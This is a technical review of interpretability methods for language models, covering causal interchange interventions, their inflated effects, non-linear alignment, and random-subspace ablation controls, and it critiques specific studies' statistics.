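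They illustrate this in two dimensions with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (1, 1). Whole-state patching has an effect of 1. The best single direction lies halfway between Δ and w, at 22.5° to each. The part of Δ along this direction is (0.854, 0.354), which has an effect of 0.854 + 0.354 ≈ 1.21. The remainder, (0.146, −0.354), has an effect of about −0.21, which brings the total back to 1.

Changing the input does not change the second coordinate. The swap moves it by 0.354 because the chosen direction is tilted, and swapping the remainder too would move it back. A larger effect therefore does not mean that the direction isolates the variable better. In this example, the activation changes along Δ, and swapping along Δ gives an effect of exactly 1.

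The network with two copies of a bit contained a mild case of the same thing. A swap at about 36° produced a sum of 3.16, although swapping the whole state produced only 3. When a single Δ and w describe all the pairs, the largest possible effect of one direction, as a multiple of the whole-state effect, is

½ × (1 + 1/cos θ)

where θ is the angle between Δ and w. The multiple is 1.207 at 45° and approaches infinity as θ approaches 90°. At exactly 90°, as with Δ = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), whole-state patching has no effect but the halfway direction has an effect of 0.5. Tanyel and Ayvaz identify this as the form of the illusion that Makelov and colleagues described.

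Comparing effect sizes does not identify every case, however. In Makelov and colleagues' toy network, the supposedly illusory swap has exactly the same effect as swapping the whole state, so there is no excess. Conversely, the residual-stream direction they validated in GPT-2 has a larger effect than swapping the whole state, with a decrease of 140.7% against 123.6%. Whole-state patching provides a reference for the size of an effect but does not show whether the direction is the right one.

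### Changing only the training objective

To find out where the excess comes from, Tanyel and Ayvaz trained single directions at the final activation with different objectives, starting from the same random directions for each objective. They used 14 models, from 124 million to 32 billion parameters, and 90 tasks. After they excluded combinations with too little data or no clear total effect, 1,168 remained.

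With cross-entropy, the usual DAS objective, the learned swap had an effect larger than T in 1,103 of these cases. The median effect was 1.64 to 3.00 times T, depending on the model. Cross-entropy is lowest only when the model gives the predicted answer a probability of 1, which even the source run rarely does. The loss therefore keeps falling as the effect grows, even after the swap has matched the source.

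They then replaced cross-entropy with the squared difference between each swap's effect and that pair's total effect, T. The median swap effect was within 3.0% of T. Another objective, which matches the source run's probabilities for all possible next tokens, gave medians of 0.91 to 1.06 times T. The networks, data and starting directions were the same, so the large excess under cross-entropy must come mainly from the objective. The network determines how large the effect can be. On tasks with two possible answers, the median angle between Δ and w was 79.7°, for which the formula gives a maximum of about 3.3 times T.

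Tanyel and Ayvaz tested whether the reference is too low because copying the whole activation also brings in an unrelated feature that works against the variable. The sentence pairs in their grammar tasks had differed in both the noun and whether it was singular or plural. When they changed only singular to plural, cross-entropy DAS still exceeded T in all 84 cases. The excess also remained on new prompts asking for facts about entities such as cities, in 223 of the 224 cases where some direction could exceed T.

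Inside the network, whole-state patching at one token position usually moves the answer by less than T, because other positions also carry relevant information. The researchers therefore measured this effect separately at each site. In six small models, cross-entropy DAS had a significantly larger effect than whole-state patching at 16,489 of 18,221 sites. For example, at layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, swapping the whole activation at the verb of a short movie review moved the answer by 0.09 T, while swapping one learned direction of that activation moved it by 0.86 T.

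Much of this excess depends on attention. When the researchers fixed all later attention patterns at their values from the base run, the learned effect at the verb fell from 0.86 T to 0.09 T, about the same as the whole-state effect. Across all sites, fixing attention removed 58% of the excess but kept 90% of the whole-state effect. A learned swap can make later tokens attend to a position much more than a whole-state swap does.

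At 4,300 sites, swapping the learned direction changed the output, but patching the whole state had no significant effect, either alone or combined with a swap at one other place in the same layer. Most of the learned effects were small (median 0.04 T). Still, a researcher who mapped only these effects might conclude that the network uses these sites, although it passes almost nothing through them.

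Swaps along an untrained direction can also have a larger effect than whole-state patching. Across the sites in most of the tasks, swaps along the difference between class means had 0.88 times the effect of whole-state patching, and swaps along the average gradient had 0.93 times, but swaps along the direction halfway between the two had 2.11 times. The choice of direction causes the excess, and objectives that reward a larger effect select such directions. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained with a squared error aimed at each site's whole-state effect, the learned effect stayed close to that target.

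CausalGym, a benchmark of grammar tasks, ranks methods by how strongly their swaps change the log odds. On the ten tasks unaffected by an indexing error in its released code, DAS scored above whole-state patching in all 90 comparisons, and the other methods did so in 76 of 600. Some of DAS's lead therefore reflects its training objective. CausalGym also has a stricter score, which subtracts a method's result on a control task with arbitrary labels. By this score, DAS was typically no better than whole-state patching at seven of the nine model sizes.

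IIA can also show an excess, but less clearly because it cannot exceed 1.00. At the final activation, the median accuracy per model was 0.96 to 1.00 for cross-entropy DAS and 0.93 to 0.97 for whole-state patching. Whole-state patching accuracy here equals the model's own accuracy on the source inputs, so a swap can be more accurate than the model it is meant to explain. If both accuracies are 1.00, IIA cannot show an excess.

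Steele and colleagues compare a trained subspace with random ones, which guards against an effect that almost any direction would have. It doesn't guard against the excess effect that comes from training, because a direction selected in training for a large effect will also have a larger effect than random directions. A study of a learned subspace therefore needs both this comparison and a control for the training.

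These findings leave the basic claim of sufficiency in place, since swapping the subspace does change the output. But they undermine the inference that a larger effect means a better-located variable. The reference can also miss a variable if the network needs three places together to carry it, since patching only one or two of them may show no effect. Inside the networks, Tanyel and Ayvaz tested only single directions, and all fourteen models were base models without instruction tuning.

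### Non-linear maps and untrained networks

In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allow any reversible function in place of the rotation in DAS. They warn that such a function can align any network with any algorithm, because it can do the computation itself. Their proof assumes that different inputs produce different activations and that the later layers can produce every possible output.

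Their experiments show that this can happen in practice. They trained non-linear maps on the Mary and John task using untrained Pythia language models with random weights, and the swaps reached an IIA of 100%. On the original DAS paper's task of comparing two pairs of items, non-linear maps exceeded 80% IIA in randomly initialised networks. They also aligned the Mary and John task to the smallest trained Pythia models, which cannot solve it.

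A perfect score from such a map shows only that the activation contains enough information to determine the right answer, and that some activation makes the later layers produce that answer. But a search restricted to linear maps may miss variables that are encoded non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this trade-off the non-linear representation dilemma and know of no principled way to decide how complex a map should be.

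The theorem does not cover linear subspaces, so it does not overturn the results for Alpaca or the other language models in the previous section. Linearity is only a partial safeguard, though, because Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that a single direction is enough to produce an excess. They also cite a remark in the CausalGym paper that DAS finds causal effects even in a newly initialised model. Running the same search on a randomly initialised copy of the network shows how much of a score the search can produce without any learned computation.

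Sutter and colleagues did find one difference between trained and untrained networks. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough to reach a perfect IIA. The complexity of the map a network requires may therefore be more informative than the IIA score.

### Activations that the model does not normally produce

Every swap combines parts of two activations, and the result may be unlike anything the model produces by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such activations divergent. Suppose all natural activations for one class lie in a disc of radius 1 centred at the origin. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on its edge. Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove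 that enough swaps of this kind will produce a point outside almost any shape, except a box aligned with the swapped coordinates.

They also measured the problem in real models with three methods, including the Boundless DAS swaps from the Alpaca study. In each case, the altered activations were farther from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. Such methods can still have high accuracy, so a good IIA does not show that the activations were realistic.

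Divergence cannot affect the answer if the later layers are unaffected by the unusual part of an activation, or if they respond only to the sign of a coordinate and the swap produces an unusually large value with the right sign. Divergence is a problem when it activates a pathway that the model does not otherwise use, or changes behaviour that the experiment does not measure. The dormant direction in Makelov and colleagues' toy network is an example of the first problem, because the swap sets h₂ to 2 although it is 0 for every natural input.

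Whether a divergence matters also depends on the researcher's claim. Moving an activation along directions that a weight matrix ignores does not change the matrix's output, so it does not affect claims about that output. But it can change the contributions of individual weights in ways that cancel out, which can mislead a researcher who wants to explain those weights.

Grant and colleagues added a term to the training objective that keeps swapped activations closer to natural ones. In the Alpaca experiment, this reduced the divergence while the swaps remained equally accurate, so the answers had evidently not depended on all of the unusual movement in the original swaps. This strengthens the claim that Alpaca has a subspace sufficient to change its answer, because such a subspace still works when the activations are more realistic. It does not rule out unused pathways altogether. Tanyel and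 Ayvaz point out that a swap along one direction is never longer than the full difference between two natural activations, so it can open such a pathway without making an unusually large change.

### A subspace that carries a different variable

A researcher can also be wrong about what a subspace represents, even when swapping it works and the model depends on it. *Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* (2026) studied arithmetic verification, in which a model judges whether a calculation is correct. In three instruction-tuned language models, DAS found a subspace that seemed to represent arithmetic truth. Swapping it could steer wrong judgements towards the right ones.

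The researchers then trained one probe on the subspace to predict whether the calculation was correct, and another to predict whether the model would judge it correct. On new examples, the first performed at chance and the second was right every time. The subspace therefore carried the model's leaning towards one answer, whether or not that answer was true.

The swaps could not reveal this because there are only two possible answers, so reversing a wrong judgement always makes it right. Suppose a model wrongly rejects "17 + 26 = 43". Copying in a leaning towards "correct" from another input makes the model accept the calculation, which is the right judgement. A subspace that carried the truth would produce the same change.

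The probes could separate the two variables only because the model misjudged some of the new examples. If it had always been right, its judgement would have matched the truth on every example, and both probes would have scored 100%. To tell a variable apart from the model's answer, researchers need to test inputs on which the two differ.

The subspace is still sufficient to change the model's judgement, but "truth" is the wrong label for it. In the same study, when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, they corrected their mistakes by a route that bypassed the subspace. The subspace's role in immediate answers therefore does not imply that it is necessary when the models can reason first.

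## The geometry of removing a random subspace

The damage that ablating a random control subspace can do depends mainly on k/d, the number of directions removed divided by the width of the residual stream. Removing 4 random directions out of 2,304 leaves the state almost unchanged, while removing 100 out of 128 removes most of it.

### Drawing a random subspace

The usual way to draw a random k-dimensional subspace is to fill a d × k matrix with independent draws from the standard normal distribution and orthonormalise its columns, for example by QR decomposition, to get a basis U. The resulting subspace is uniformly random, meaning that rotating the whole space leaves its distribution unchanged. This holds because the probability density of a vector of independent standard normal numbers depends only on its length, so no direction is preferred. Choosing k coordinates at random would not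 have this property, because it could only select subspaces aligned with the axes.

Now take any fixed direction v of length 1. We can extend the k columns of U to a full set of d random orthonormal directions. The squared coordinates of v along these d directions add up to 1, and by symmetry they all have the same average, which must be 1/d. The k coordinates inside the subspace therefore hold, on average,

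E‖Uᵀv‖² = k/d

of the squared length of v. To find the spread around this average, we can fix the subspace and draw v at random, since only their relative orientation matters. Let the subspace consist of the first k coordinates, and let v be a normal vector g divided by its length. The share of v inside the subspace is then

(g₁² + … + g_k²) / (g₁² + … + g_d²)

which follows a Beta distribution with parameters k/2 and (d − k)/2. Its variance is 2k(d − k) / (d²(d + 2)).

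The table applies these formulas to four settings from published experiments. *When and How Long?* (Fadnavis, Kanakaraj and Wyss, 2026) removed 4 of the 2,304 dimensions of the language model Gemma 2 2B. The other three come from *Refit the Probe*, which removed up to 100 of 128 dimensions from small four-layer models and up to 256 of 768 from the pretrained models Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M.

| Directions removed | Average share of a fixed direction removed | Standard deviation | Typical length left |
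|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 2,304 | 0.17% | 0.12 points | 99.9% |
| 32 of 128 | 25% | 5.4 points | 87% |
| 256 of 768 | 33% | 2.4 points | 82% |
| 100 of 128 | 78% | 5.1 points | 47% |

A control that removes a random 4-dimensional subspace from 2,304 dimensions is nearly harmless by construction. Even if the model depended entirely on one direction, 99 out of 100 such subspaces would contain less than 0.6% of that direction's squared length. The comparison still rules out the already remote possibility that removing any four directions breaks the model.

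Removing 100 of 128 dimensions leaves only 28, so the model loses any information that needs more than 28 independent directions. Two 100-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space must also share at least 100 + 100 − 128 = 72 dimensions, so ablating a random control subspace of this size always removes most of the learned one. If both ablations ruin the model, the comparison provides little evidence about whether the learned directions are special.

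### Equal dimension is not equal energy

The same result gives the share of an activation's energy (its squared length) that lies inside a random subspace. Setting v to h/‖h‖ shows that ablating a random subspace removes, on average, k/d of the energy of any activation h. This holds for each activation separately, so it holds for any dataset, whatever its covariance. If M is the average of hhᵀ over the data, the average energy inside U is trace(UᵀMU), and its mean over random subspaces is (k/d) × trace(M). For mean ablation, the same rule applies to h − μ, the activation's deviation from the mean.

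A learned subspace can hold much more of the variance than a random subspace of equal size, because its directions can follow the data and real activations tend to vary much more along some directions than others. Fadnavis and colleagues averaged Gemma's activations at an early layer for each day of the year, and found that the variance of these 365 averages had an effective rank of 11.5. Effective rank equals r when the variance is spread evenly over r directions. If the variance were spread evenly over 12 of the 2,304 dimensions, four of those 12 would hold a third of it, about 190 times as much as a random four-dimensional subspace would hold on average.

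The subspace they learned in that model was less extreme but still far from random. Ablating it removed a component averaging 19.4% of the activation's length, while random four-dimensional subspaces removed 4.1%, close to the 4.2% that √(4/2304) predicts. The learned subspace therefore held about 22 times as much of the activation's energy, or squared length (3.8% against 0.17%).

Ablating the learned subspace in Fadnavis and colleagues' work removes far more energy from the activations than ablating a random subspace or one found by a probe. The latter two ablations disturb the activations about as much as each other and do almost no damage. Fadnavis and colleagues argue from this that a general disturbance cannot explain the damage from the learned subspace, but ruling that out would take a control that removes as much energy as the learned subspace does.

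A subspace can also hold less energy than a random one. In the same model, the part removed along the probe's four directions had only 3.1% of the full vector's length, or about 0.10% of its energy. *Refit the Probe* describes one way this can happen. Researchers often rescale every coordinate to the same variance before training a probe. Converting the probe's direction back to the original coordinates divides each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation, which gives extra weight to coordinates that hardly vary. Most probe directions in that study carried tens of times the energy of a random direction, but those for one task in Mamba-130M carried about the same.

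### Principal angles between subspaces

Two k-dimensional subspaces can coincide, be orthogonal, or partly overlap. Their overlap is described by k principal angles. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. Each subsequent angle is the smallest between directions orthogonal to those already chosen in their respective subspaces. If the columns of U and W are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces, the singular values of UᵀW are the cosines of the principal angles.

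The sum of the squared cosines measures the total overlap, which is 0 when the subspaces are orthogonal and k when they are identical. If U is random, it contains on average k/d of the squared length of each of the k directions in W, so the expected total is k²/d. The average squared cosine is therefore k/d.

Random low-dimensional subspaces of a wide residual stream are thus typically nearly perpendicular. For k = 4 and d = 2,304, a squared cosine of k/d corresponds to an angle of 87.6°. Fadnavis and colleagues use this formula, arccos √(k/d), for the average angle between random subspaces, but it slightly underestimates that angle because the average cosine is smaller than the square root of the average squared cosine. The average in their 100 random draws was 88.0°.

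Large differences in overlap can also look small when expressed as angles. With the same k and d, two subspaces with ten times the overlap expected by chance could still lie at about 82° to each other, so the ratio of the overlap to k/d is easier to interpret. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports this ratio for four-dimensional subspaces of a model with d = 5,120. Each subspace captured how the activations differed when the prompt described the speaker as reckless or as cautious, in one of four subject areas. The average squared cosine between the subspaces for different subject areas was 0.513, which is 657 times the 0.00078 expected by chance and corresponds to angles of about 45°.

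### Three propositions about angle and damage

Fadnavis and colleagues use principal angles to predict how much damage an ablation will do. They distinguish the probe's subspace from the mediator, the subspace through which the activation affects the output. Their argument has three propositions.

According to Proposition 1, the probe and the mediator generally point in different directions. For activations h with mean zero and covariance Σ, the direction that best predicts a variable z is proportional to Σ⁻¹c, where c is the average of z × h. The direction whose removal changes a smooth output f the most is approximately the leading eigenvector of G, the average of ∇f∇fᵀ, where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to h. This approximation assumes that the activations are isotropic (have equal energy in every direction) and ignores the curvature of f. The two directions coincide only if Σ⁻¹c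 is the leading eigenvector of G, and the paper identifies no structural reason why a deep network should satisfy that condition.

The probe and the mediator coincide when the output is f = w · h and the variable z is that output. Then c = Σw, so the probe direction is w, and the gradient is also w everywhere. A network trained to report a variable could move towards this case. The proposition therefore shows that a probe and a mediator can differ, but not that they must be nearly perpendicular. The angle between them has to be measured in each model.

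Proposition 2 is the result above that the squared cosines for random subspaces sum to k²/d on average. It is exact and needs no assumptions about the network or its activations.

Proposition 3 connects the angles to the size of the effect, under three assumptions:

- The output depends only on the activation's coordinates in the mediator, which has m dimensions.
- The output changes by at most L for each unit of change in those coordinates.
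- The activations are isotropic, with an average squared coordinate of σ² along every direction.

Ablating a subspace whose principal angles to the mediator are θᵢ then changes the output by a mean square of at most

L²σ² × Σ cos²θᵢ

For a random k-dimensional subspace, the sum averages km/d. If the ablated subspace contains the whole mediator, and the output also changes by at least ℓ per unit, the mean squared change is at least ℓ²σ²m. Dividing this minimum by the maximum for a random subspace gives

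(ℓ/L)² × d/k

When ℓ and L are about equal, this is d/k, or 576 for 4 of 2,304.

We should expect a specificity ratio of d/k if the ablated subspace contains the mediator. A subspace with no special role would do about as much damage as a random one, so its ratio would be near 1. Fadnavis and colleagues report a ratio near 1 for a random subspace in their comparison of methods, yet they call d/k the null value. They treat the ratio of 1,050 in their calendar experiment as evidence because it exceeds d/k, which is 576 there. A ratio of 100 would fall short of the prediction for a mediator but still be far above chance.

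In a simple linear example, the output is the first coordinate of a 2304-dimensional isotropic activation with variance 1 in each coordinate. Removing a four-dimensional subspace that contains this coordinate changes the output by a mean square of 1. Removing a random four-dimensional subspace changes it by 4/2304 on average, so the ratio is 576. If we compare one random subspace with the average of many others, the expected ratio is 1.

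The paper's proof also requires the output to change by at least ℓ, the minimum sensitivity, per unit of distance between any two points in the mediator. No continuous single-number output can satisfy this when the mediator has two or more dimensions, because some different points must share an output. For example, the output v₁ + v₂ is 1 at both (1, 0) and (0, 1). A weaker condition on the average change would be enough for the result, but the paper does not state one.

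### Real activations and the assumptions

The isotropy assumption fails badly for activations whose variance has an effective rank of 11.5 in 2,304 dimensions. We can work out how this changes the predicted ratio. Let e be the mediator's energy share. Ablating the mediator removes e‖h‖² from it. A random subspace removes a vector of squared length about (k/d)‖h‖², and only about m/d of that lies in the mediator. The ratio of the two disturbances is therefore approximately

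(d/k) × e / (m/d)

The second factor, e / (m/d), is the mediator's energy divided by the energy of a random subspace of the same size. It equals 1 when activations are isotropic. If the learned subspace in Gemma is the mediator, the factor is about 22, and the predicted ratio rises from 576 to roughly 12,000. So a learned subspace can have a much larger effect than a random one partly because it holds more energy.

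A comparison in the same paper confirms that angles alone do not determine the damage. The top four principal components lay at an average of 86.7° to the learned subspace, only slightly closer than random subspaces do, but removing them lowered accuracy by 18.5 percentage points, against about 0.24 for random subspaces. These components capture the most variance that any four directions can, so removing them may disturb the mediator much more than the angles suggest. They may also affect the output without going through the learned subspace. In that case, the assumption that the output depends only on the mediator also fails. Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that a subspace at right angles to the mediator can affect the output by other routes.

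They did not test the sensitivity assumption directly, but they propose doing so by adding changes of increasing size inside and outside the learned subspace and measuring the resulting error. One of their results already counts against treating the output as roughly linear. When they removed each of the four learned directions separately, the increases in the model's loss summed to 1.16, but removing all four together raised the loss by 68.8.

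Even if every assumption held, the bounds would concern the squared change in a continuous output, while the specificity ratio in the experiments compares drops in accuracy. A ratio of 576 in squared change is a ratio of only 24 in typical change. Accuracy falls only when the change is large enough to make a wrong answer the most probable. If no random ablation does this, the accuracy ratio has a denominator of zero, even if the difference in output is modest. The propositions therefore give a reason to expect more damage from removing a mediator than from removing a random subspace, but they do not predict a value for the accuracy ratio.

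### Why removing most of the state may cost no accuracy

The same threshold can protect a model from a very large ablation. *Refit the Probe* trained its small transformer, with a width of 128, on three tasks. After each symbol, the model had to report one of the following:

- whether the number of ones so far was odd or even (parity)
- which of six permutations resulted from combining all the steps so far
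- how many brackets were open, from 0 to 10

Removing about 96 random directions caused a chance-normalised drop of only 0.001 on parity and 0.039 on permutations. On bracket depth, the drop was 0.038 after removing 32 random directions and 0.586 after removing 100.

There is a possible geometric explanation, which the paper does not test. Suppose the model stores parity as y = +1 or −1 along a unit vector v, and its output layer reads the state along the same direction. After the ablation, the reading is y × (1 − s), where s is the share of v that the random subspace contains. Since s can't exceed 1, the reading can't change sign. With 100 of 128 directions removed, it shrinks to about 0.22y, but the model would still answer every question correctly. Transformers usually normalise the state before reading it, and restoring the state's original length would raise the reading to about 0.47y.

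The ablation also makes the reading depend on other content in the state. A vector at right angles to v had no effect on the reading before the ablation, but now typically shifts it by about 0.036 times the vector's length. The sign of the reading is therefore reliable only if the rest of the state is not much larger than the parity signal. If the rest were six times as large as the parity signal, the typical shift would be as large as the signal that remains after the ablation.

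Shrinkage should be similarly harmless for the six permutations if each has its own direction and the model selects the one closest to the state. It is more harmful for bracket depth if the model stores depth as a length along one direction. A depth of 5 would then shrink to about 1.1 after the ablation, or to 2.3 if normalisation raised it in the same proportion as before. In both cases, the model's bracket count would be too low.

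The site of the ablation is another possible explanation. The researchers removed the directions after the last of the four layers for parity and permutations, but after the first for bracket depth, so three more layers processed the damaged state. In the pretrained Mamba-130M, the sites for parity and bracket depth were both among the last four of 24 layers. Removing about 256 of its 768 dimensions at random caused an average drop of 0.013 on parity and 0.103 on bracket depth. The larger drop on bracket depth fits the geometric explanation, but its standard deviation over four training runs was 0.091, which is too much variation to settle which explanation is right.

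## Ablation of learned subspaces in language models, against random subspaces

Removing four random directions barely changes a wide residual stream, so if removing four learned directions ruins the model's answers, those directions must be unusual. But they may not carry the variable the researchers have in mind. How well the result supports that interpretation depends largely on how the researchers chose the directions, especially whether they chose them because removing them damages the answers.

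### The ablation protocol

An ablation test against random subspaces takes five steps:

1. Fix the site, the dimension k and the kind of ablation (zero or mean) before looking at any ablation results.
2. Learn the subspace on one set of inputs, and measure the model's clean accuracy on a separate, held-out set.
3. Ablate the learned subspace on the held-out inputs and record the drop in accuracy.
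4. Draw many random k-dimensional subspaces and ablate each one at the same site, in the same way and on the same inputs.
5. Compare the learned drop with the whole distribution of random drops, as well as with their mean.

The number of random draws limits the strength of the evidence. If the learned subspace were no different from the N random ones, it would do the most damage with probability 1/(N + 1). This probability is 3.8% with 25 random subspaces and 1% with 99. The calculation assumes that the method for choosing the learned subspace did not favour damaging ones.

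The number of inputs also limits how precisely accuracy can be measured. On 100 questions, accuracy can only change in steps of one percentage point, and a model that scores 0 out of 100 could still have a true accuracy of up to about 3%.

### The calendar-duration experiment

Fadnavis and colleagues followed a version of this protocol with questions such as "How many days between March 15th and June 22nd?" Their main model, Gemma 2 2B, answered 42% of the questions correctly. To choose the site, they trained a probe at every layer to predict the day of the year and took the layer where the probe did best, which was layer 1, near the start of the 26-layer model.

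The probe explained 98% of the variance in the date, coded as a position on a circle so that 31 December lies next to 1 January. In one run, removing its directions lowered accuracy by only 0.6 percentage points, from 39.5% to 38.9%, which fits a loss of two correct answers out of 332. The model therefore doesn't need the probe's directions at this layer, although they are enough to predict the date almost perfectly.

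Removing a learned four-dimensional subspace at the same layer took accuracy from 42% to 0%, while 25 random four-dimensional subspaces lowered it by 0.04 points on average. The result was similar in three other models:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without the learned subspace | Mean drop from random subspaces (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 44% | 0% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 42% | 0% | 0.04 |
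| Qwen 2.5 7B | 51% | 0% | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 51% | 6% | 0.00 |

If guesses are almost never right, the chance-normalised drop is 1 in the first three models and 0.88 in Gemma 2 9B. The two larger models each had one training run and 20 random subspaces.

Fadnavis and colleagues report training on 232 questions and testing on 100 others, but they also state that the main comparison used all 332, which would include the training questions. The reported accuracy of 42.0% fits the 100 held-out questions better, since 139 correct answers out of 332 would be 41.9% and 140 would be 42.2%. Accuracy also fell to 0% in the run that seems to have used all 332, so the collapse doesn't depend on which description is right. Overfitting to particular training questions is unlikely to explain it.

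### Why the specificity ratio is unstable

The specificity ratio divides the learned drop by the mean random drop. For Gemma 2 2B this gives 42 / 0.04 = 1,050. The mean random drop is averaged over 2,500 answers (25 random subspaces with 100 questions each), so 0.04 points is a net loss of one answer. A net loss of two answers would have given a ratio of 525, no net loss would have left it undefined, and a net gain of one would have given −1,050. In all these cases, random ablation would have barely changed accuracy, and the learned ablation would still have removed every correct answer.

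The mean random drop has a standard error of 0.19 points, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.33 to 0.41 and includes zero. Dividing 42 by values in this range gives ratios above about 103 or below about −129, the interval that Fadnavis and colleagues report. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, whose random drop is clearly above zero, the interval for the ratio is 122 to 1,101.

The random drop in the two larger models was exactly zero, so the ratio has no finite value. One of the paper's tables still lists a ratio above 500,000 for Qwen 2.5 7B, and another lists 51 million, because they replace zero with different tiny numbers. If the test again used 100 questions, one more wrong answer across the 20 random ablations would have given a ratio of 1,020. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that specificity strengthens with scale, but the ratio grows because the random drop shrinks, while the learned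 drop hardly changes with model size (44, 42, 51 and 45 points).

Ratios can also distort comparisons between methods. By the same calculation, the harmless probe would have a ratio of 0.6 / 0.04 = 15. The 18.5-point drop for the top four principal components gives a ratio of only about 77, because the paper divides it by a random drop of 0.24 from a different set of runs. The learned subspace then looks 14 times as damaging as the principal components, although its drop is only 2.3 times as large. The paper also reports a ratio of 288 for 50 directions from a sparse autoencoder, but the denominator comes from random subspaces with only four dimensions.

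Fadnavis and colleagues acknowledge that the ratio is sensitive to sampling. They also report the difference, which is the drop from ablating the learned subspace minus the drop from ablating a random one. It is between 42 and 51 points in all four models. The difference is a better summary than the ratio whenever random ablation has almost no effect.

### A subspace selected for damage

Fadnavis and colleagues trained their subspace by removing it from the activations, measuring the probability that the model then gave to the right answer, and adjusting the subspace accordingly. They call it a DAS subspace, although they did not train it with swaps.

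They are inconsistent about whether the training minimises or maximises the negative log-likelihood, which is −log of the probability of the right answer. In the main text and the pseudocode they minimise it, which would find the directions that the model can most easily do without. Elsewhere they describe maximising it, which would find the directions whose removal does the most damage. The results fit the second description. The reported final values are around −105, and a negative log-likelihood cannot be below zero, so the training code presumably reversed the sign to maximise it.

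The experiment therefore compares a subspace trained to cause damage with 25 random ones. A four-dimensional subspace of a 2,304-dimensional space has 4 × 2,300 = 9,200 free parameters, and gradient descent adjusted them for 400 steps to make the model fail. We should expect this search to find a more damaging subspace than random draws would in any network with a weak spot, so the 1/(N + 1) calculation does not apply. Testing on held-out questions doesn't solve this, because a subspace that disrupts something general will disrupt it on new questions too. A fairer comparison would include control subspaces given the same kind of training.

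A search for the direction whose ablation lowers accuracy most can select one that carries no information about the input. Suppose a small network has the hidden state (x, c), where x is a bit, +1 or −1, and c is 1 on every input. The network outputs x if c is above 0.5, and "unknown" otherwise. Setting c to zero lowers accuracy from 100% to 0%, while setting x to zero would lower it only to chance, 50%, so the search would select c. Swapping c between inputs changes nothing, because its value is always the same, so training with swaps would not favor c.

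Mean ablation would also reveal the problem, because replacing c with its average of 1 would do no harm. Fadnavis and colleagues set the subspace's contents to zero, so a constant like c could have contributed to their result.

Some of their findings do look more like a breakdown than a loss of information about dates. After the ablation, the first token of the model's answer was never a whole number. The rise of 68.8 in the loss, mentioned earlier, means that the probability of the right answer fell by a factor of about 10³⁰. If the model had lost only the information about dates, it could still have spread its probability evenly over 365 possible durations, which would give a loss of only 5.9. Removing three of the four directions raised the loss by 3.0, and removing only the fourth raised it by 0.08, so nearly all the damage appears only when all four are removed. Fadnavis and colleagues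 infer that the four directions work as a unit. That may be right, but an abrupt failure of the later layers would produce the same pattern.

### Tests on other questions

The best evidence against a general breakdown comes from 240 prompts that had nothing to do with the calendar. They tested addition, counting and "ordinal" questions about how many items are left after removing some. Fadnavis and colleagues ablated the calendar subspace on all of them:

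| Prompts | Clean accuracy | Accuracy without the calendar subspace |
|---|---|---|
| Addition (80) | 100% | 100% |
| Counting (80) | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinal (80) | 37.5% | 27.5% |

The model could still produce numbers and add them, so the subspace is not necessary for every numerical answer. However, before ablation the model answered every addition and counting question correctly, perhaps by a wide margin, but fewer than half of the duration questions. Only the ordinal controls had a baseline accuracy similar to that of the duration questions, and the ablation removed 8 of their 30 correct answers. Fadnavis and colleagues suggest that ordinal and duration questions share a step, since both require finding the difference between two quantities. In a smaller test, the ablation also changed the most probable next token in 3 of 20 ordinary text completions, while ablating random subspaces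 changed none.

The effect depended partly on wording. Ablating the same subspace removed all of the correct answers with the original wording, but only about half when the questions were phrased as explicit comparisons, where accuracy fell from 17.5% to 8.5%. If the subspace simply carried the interval between two dates, the wording should have made less difference.

Fadnavis and colleagues also trained new subspaces for two other tasks. Ablating one lowered accuracy on 25 single-digit sums from 100% to 32%, and ablating the other lowered accuracy on 60 questions about positions on a number line from 20% to 0%. Since ablating the calendar subspace had left addition intact, different tasks are evidently vulnerable to the loss of different subspaces. The new results are weaker evidence of what those subspaces contain, because a search for a subspace whose removal lowers accuracy may well succeed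 on most tasks.

### Changing the dimension

In Gemma 2 2B, accuracy was 4% after removing a two-dimensional subspace and 0% after removing four or six dimensions. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B, it was 7% after removing two dimensions, 0% after four, 11% after eight and 9% after twelve. Fadnavis and colleagues conclude that the model uses a four-dimensional subspace. Five training runs on Gemma with different starting points support this to some extent. Each produced a four-dimensional subspace whose removal left accuracy at 2% or less, and the subspaces were only 12° to 34° apart.

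The results for larger subspaces are harder to reconcile with the model relying on a single four-dimensional subspace. If it did, the most damaging twelve-dimensional subspace should contain that one, and ablating it should do at least as much damage. In Qwen, ablating the twelve-dimensional subspace did less damage, and none of its directions came within 18° of any direction in the four-dimensional one. Ablating it still removed 35 of the 44 points. Ablating quite different subspaces can therefore ruin performance on the task, although Fadnavis and colleagues point out that larger subspaces are also harder to optimise.

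### A subspace chosen for its structure

Xu and colleagues avoided selection for damage by choosing their subspaces from the activations alone. Their task, in which a model names what a description refers to, drew on 1,854 object concepts. They collected the activations at the last token of each prompt, kept the principal components that held 95% of the variance, and looked for a structure that the middle and late layers had in common. For this they used generalised canonical correlation analysis, which minimises

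Σ ‖G − X_ℓ W_ℓ‖²

over the chosen layers ℓ. Each row of X_ℓ is one concept's activation at layer ℓ, and W_ℓ projects it to r coordinates. G holds one shared set of r coordinates per concept, with its columns required to be orthonormal so that the solution cannot shrink to zero. The fit is good when every layer, after its own projection, arranges the concepts in the same way. The researchers set r with a permutation test, so that the subspace captured more agreement than they would expect from noise. The model's answers play no part in this calculation.

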